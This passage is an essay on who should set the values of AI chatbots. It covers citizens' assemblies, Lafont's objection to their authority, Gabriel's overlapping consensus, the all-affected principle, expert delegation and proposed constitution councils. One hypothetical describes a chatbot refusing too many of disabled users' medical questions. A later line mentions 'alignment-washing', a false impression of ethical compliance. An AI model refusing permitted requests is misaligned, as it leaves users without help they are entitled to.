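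Deliberation can greatly change people's views. In a 2011 Japanese poll, support for replacing the state pension system with individual investment accounts fell from 69% of participants before deliberation to 29% afterwards. The discussion had made participants realise that they would bear the investment risk themselves.

In her book *Open Democracy*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that randomly selected assemblies take over lawmaking from elected politicians. In a symposium on the book introduced by Mansbridge, Landemore argues that such assemblies draw on more varied views and information than parliaments, which have too many members who are wealthy, urban, educated and male. She adds that officials accepted at least half of a mini-public's recommendations in 81% of the 55 cases with data. This is evidence that mini-publics influence governments, but it doesn't show whether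 the people who weren't selected accept them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes mini-publics as "lossy representations" of the public, which keep its main features but blur some details. For example, the views of small minorities could disappear.

Most groups of raters have a much weaker claim to speak for the public than a citizens' assembly does. People outside the crowdwork site had no chance of selection, so raters can't claim to speak for them on the grounds that everyone had an equal chance. Raters also usually work alone, without a briefing or a discussion, so they can't claim to know what the public would think on reflection. They can claim only to resemble the public on the attributes that somebody checked.

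### Lafont's objection

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, accepts that mini-publics can be representative and deliberate well, but denies that this gives them the right to decide for everyone else. In her view, people govern themselves only if they can endorse the rules they live under as their own, and a mini-public's deliberation does nothing to persuade those who weren't there.

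If the panel should decide because it is better informed, it is unclear why its members have to resemble the public. Experts might decide better still, and so might a panel chosen the way courts select juries, by excluding anyone likely to be biased. The argument also makes elections hard to justify, since it implies that uninformed opinion deserves no special weight.

The panel's members are like the public in being ordinary citizens with no donors or careers to protect, but that likeness doesn't give everyone reason to trust them. People outside the panel can accept its decision on trust only if its members also share their values. In a divided society, a representative panel splits as the public does, so the majority on the panel doesn't share the values of the minority outside. In Lafont's example, somebody who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce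 when it recommends the opposite.

The more a panel's members change their minds during deliberation, the less they think like the people they are supposed to represent, and Lafont calls it "usurpation" to present their new opinion as the people's. In the Japanese poll, 58% of those who initially supported the investment accounts changed their minds, assuming nobody moved the other way. A supporter outside the panel would probably have changed their mind too, but has no way to know. Lafont objects to asking such people to defer blindly to the panel.

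Outsiders also didn't choose the panel's members and can't vote them out. In the symposium on Landemore's book, the legal scholar Ethan Leib asks how an assembly that merely explains itself can make up for the loss of that power.

The conjoint surveys fit Lafont's account. People feel better represented by someone who shares their politics, and a good panel will include such a person for almost everyone. But the other members may outvote that person, and a Green voter who is glad to see a Green member on the panel has no reason yet to accept what the others decided.

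### Publishing reasons, giving advice and asking for ratification

Fishkin replies that outsiders need not defer blindly. A panel can publish its reasons, as the Japanese panel could cite investment risk, and outsiders can judge them. Lafont had anticipated this reply, arguing that people who check the reasons are trusting their own judgement rather than the panel's, and that some of them will still disagree.

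His better reply is that somebody has to decide, so the choice is between a majority that has thought about the issue and one that hasn't, and we'd want the first for the same reason we want a jury to hear the trial before reaching a verdict. The point is stronger for AI, because the usual alternative to a panel is a company's staff, who don't resemble the public and whom the public didn't choose either. Lafont's objection applies to them at least as strongly. This makes a panel the better of the two options, but it doesn't establish that the panel has authority over the people it outvotes.

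Panels can also advise without deciding, and Lafont supports several such uses. If an informed, representative sample comes round to a minority's view, the minority can use the result to challenge the majority. For example, if a panel concluded that a chatbot refuses too many of disabled users' medical questions, those users could cite the finding and demand an answer from the company. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a later reply to her critics, Lafont still prefers such participatory uses to giving panels power. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations were also advisory, but their advice went to the companies.

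Public ratification answers the objection more fully, because it gives outsiders a vote. Landemore herself says in the symposium that the whole system needs referenda to be legitimate. Ireland held a referendum on abortion after a citizens' assembly on the subject, but voters decided only whether parliament could legislate, not whether to adopt the assembly's detailed recommendations. Lafont also points out that if voters haven't followed the deliberation, their uninformed opinions may cancel out whatever it achieved.

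The historian of political thought Daniela Cammack suggests in the same symposium that some decisions should be open to anyone who turns up. She argues that we can only infer that those who stayed away were content to let others decide if everybody who wanted to take part could have done so. Landemore answers that open meetings take time many people don't have and attract an unrepresentative crowd. The same applies to a public comment form for a chatbot's rules, where the most motivated people would write most of the comments.

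The two methods can correct each other. A panel selected by lottery could draft a rule, anyone could object to it, and a wider vote could confirm it. The electorate for that vote already exists for a national law, but somebody would have to define one for a chatbot.

### A fair procedure for people who disagree about values

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, gives two reasons why a developer can't avoid the problem by finding out what is morally right and training the model accordingly. First, no existing moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth. Second, even if one did, its supporters couldn't convince everybody else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it.

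Gabriel asks instead whether there is a fair way to choose principles while people continue to disagree. He borrows the idea of an "overlapping consensus" from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people support the same principles for one subject, possibly for different reasons, even if they disagree about how to live. For example, some people defend human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare.

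Principles that each person can endorse from within their own outlook offer dissenters more than a majority vote does, but they may give little guidance. For example, a consensus against torture doesn't settle how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying. Gabriel notes that rights against violence and interference have wide support but leave many choices open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

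Good principles may also not be enough if people had no part in choosing them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that the best answer is probably principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that the legitimacy of such principles depends on first recognising people's right to speak about and influence them.

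### Who is entitled to a say

A common answer is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, an intuition Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle*. A national sample for a global product fails this test. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Even if every American were among them, most users would live elsewhere, and a perfectly representative US panel would give those users no say.

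Sampling users around the world would be an improvement, but it would still leave out people who are affected without using the product. For example, a patient can be affected by what a chatbot tells her doctor, and a public figure by what it tells strangers about him.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that the principle is coherent only on an expansive reading associated with the political theorist Robert Goodin, and that this reading cannot be used to settle who should be included, which was the principle's purpose. Who is affected also depends on which options are under discussion, so someone has to set the agenda before anyone can work out who should have been consulted about it.

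An alternative principle gives a say to those subject to a decision. That would cover a user whose request the model refuses, but perhaps not the doctor's patient. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither principle suits every case, and Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds both unsatisfactory. He thinks who decides can't be separated from where the decision applies and which issues it covers.

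That suggestion is useful for AI. A German panel could decide how a chatbot discusses German elections with people in Germany. Whether the chatbot helps anyone build a biological weapon concerns people everywhere, so that decision needs the widest possible consultation. National and global questions won't always be easy to separate. Gabriel doubts that AI can be split up by country, because the internet's basic design had worldwide effects despite governments' attempts to localise it. He also warns that some practices with wide local support are oppressive, so a national majority can't make the final decision on everything.

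### Giving more weight to those most at risk

The all-affected principle doesn't imply that everyone should have an equal say. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if a person's right to participate rests on their interests, people with more at stake may deserve more influence.

Suppose a change to a chatbot's rules on self-harm would make it slightly more convenient for 95 people in 100 and put the other five in serious danger. With equal votes, the change passes easily. The five can block it only if each of their votes counts for more than 19 of the others, and giving them that much weight may be defensible. They may also know things the others don't, such as which replies make a crisis worse.

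Oversampling alone does not give them this power, because researchers often weight the extra people back down. To protect the five, the developer has to keep the extra weight or give them a veto.

This approach gives more weight to dissenters at high risk, and those at low risk know that their votes count for less. It is harder to apply when a rule can harm people by being either too permissive or too strict. Some teenagers are at risk because a chatbot says too much about sex, and others because it refuses to tell them about contraception. The developer must decide whose exposure counts, and members of the same exposed group may also disagree.

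### Leaving it to experts or the developer

Some decisions need knowledge that an ordinary panel doesn't have, or a faster response than it can give. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are poorly suited to investigating technical incidents, where open discussion could spread dangerous information. Emergencies raise a similar problem, although Xiyue insists that public authority should still operate within limits set democratically in advance. Developers can also argue that they see patterns across millions of conversations, and that they are the ones who have to answer for the product.

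In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts put them into practice. He cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts on AI safeguards more than the federal government or the industry, which supports using independent experts rather than the developer's own.

The division is harder to maintain than it sounds. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely settle particular cases, so the experts would still make many of the choices about values. Buyl and colleagues warn that if nobody scrutinises such discretion, it can lead to "alignment-washing", a false impression of ethical compliance.

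Someone who disagrees with a rule may get an explanation from the experts, and can switch to another product if there is one. Neither gives them any influence over the rule, and switching doesn't help a person affected by somebody else's chatbot.

### Letting each user choose

The most direct way to avoid outvoting people is to have a chatbot give each user what they ask for, which can mean religious advice for one and secular advice for another. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle as a way to combine a user's wishes with fixed limits. Under that principle, people would be free to act as they wish unless they harm somebody else.

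For matters of taste, this serves dissenters better than any panel could. A person whose view no one else shares gets the same service as everyone else, without anyone having to measure how common that view is.

The limits on user choice still need a collective decision because, like many of OpenAI's hard rules, they protect people outside the conversation. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so the limits may forbid what a dissenter wants. And someone has to choose the default for users who never change a setting. User choice leaves a panel fewer questions to answer, but those are often the most contentious.

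### Disagreeing with a result and rejecting the procedure

A voter whose party loses usually disagrees with the result but accepts the election. Conversely, a person may like a chatbot's rules but object that a company wrote them without asking anyone. The two complaints need different remedies. A person who disagrees with a rule may be satisfied by an exception, a setting or a better argument, while someone who rejects the procedure wants a different way of choosing who decides, or a means of appeal.

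Almost all the AI experiments have measured disagreement with results, by recording whether people agreed with a statement, how highly they rated an answer, or how closely their rankings matched a set of rules. In real life, people often know when they have been left out, but in the 2022 experiment on consensus statements, for example, the excluded members didn't, so their lower ratings can't include any resentment about it.

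The conjoint surveys covered who would represent a person better, but not whether that person would accept a decision that went against them. Research on citizens' assemblies addresses acceptance more directly. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* cites earlier work in which outsiders who saw an assembly's members as "people like me" considered it more legitimate and were more willing to accept its outcome. In other experiments, an unbalanced membership could reduce legitimacy, although the effect varied between studies and respondents.

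Researchers could run a similar test for AI. They could tell people about a new chatbot rule, varying at random whether it went the person's way and whether company staff, a panel, or a panel followed by a public vote had made it. The people who disliked the rule would be the ones to watch:

effect of the panel = (share of losers who accept the panel's rule) − (share of losers who accept the same rule from staff)

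With 400 people on the losing side in each version and acceptance near 50%, the margin of error on this difference would be about 7 points. A positive result would show that people are more willing to accept losing to a panel, but not that they should be, because people may accept a procedure they have misunderstood.

### A council to choose constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) proposes giving a randomly selected group real power over AI models. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would select three constitutions, and a company would have to train a model on one of them to qualify for federal contracts that require such a model.

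The council would choose among candidate constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse the candidates and test how models trained on each one perform. Members could then judge a constitution by the behaviour it leads to as well as by its wording, which would help with the problem Razeghi raises. CAISI could also reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, and later councils could amend or replace earlier choices.

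Whether choosing three constitutions helps minorities depends on the voting rule. If a bloc of 60 of the 100 members can fill all three places, the other 40 get nothing. A proportional rule, like the one Fish and colleagues devised for lists of statements, could guarantee some representation to any 34 members who agree. Even then, each company would need to adopt only one constitution, so the minority's choice could be on the list without any company using it.

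The proposal partly answers Lafont. If Congress set up the council by law, elected representatives would have authorised it, and companies could still offer models trained on other constitutions. But Frazier expects large firms and non-profits to prefer models that meet the federal standard, which would spread the council's influence well beyond government. More people would then live with the choices of a body that represents only Americans. Those who control the briefing and the list of candidates would also have a great deal of influence, and Frazier proposes that experts from government and industry prepare the training materials.

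### Plans for a global consultation

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) sets out a plan to include the rest of the world. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. People from around the world would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referenda, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

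Landemore acknowledges that the early stages have weaknesses. Hundreds of millions of chatbot users are still an unrepresentative part of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers have their own leanings. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 models, some of which gave answers that were more secular or individualistic than those of any society in the World Values Survey. She would publish regional differences instead of averaging them away, and have people check the models' work. The resulting constitution would not be legally binding and, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, would rely on governments and campaigners invoking it.

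Other, smaller efforts are starting. Rose mentions citizens' panels on AI in Utah and Snohomish, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. It is doubtful that governments could manage such a system. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

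Landemore defends starting with an imperfect consultation by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women. Later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again, but women in many countries waited more than a century for that correction. The comparison therefore supports an interim AI constitution only if the people it left out have a definite date for changing it and a workable way to do so.
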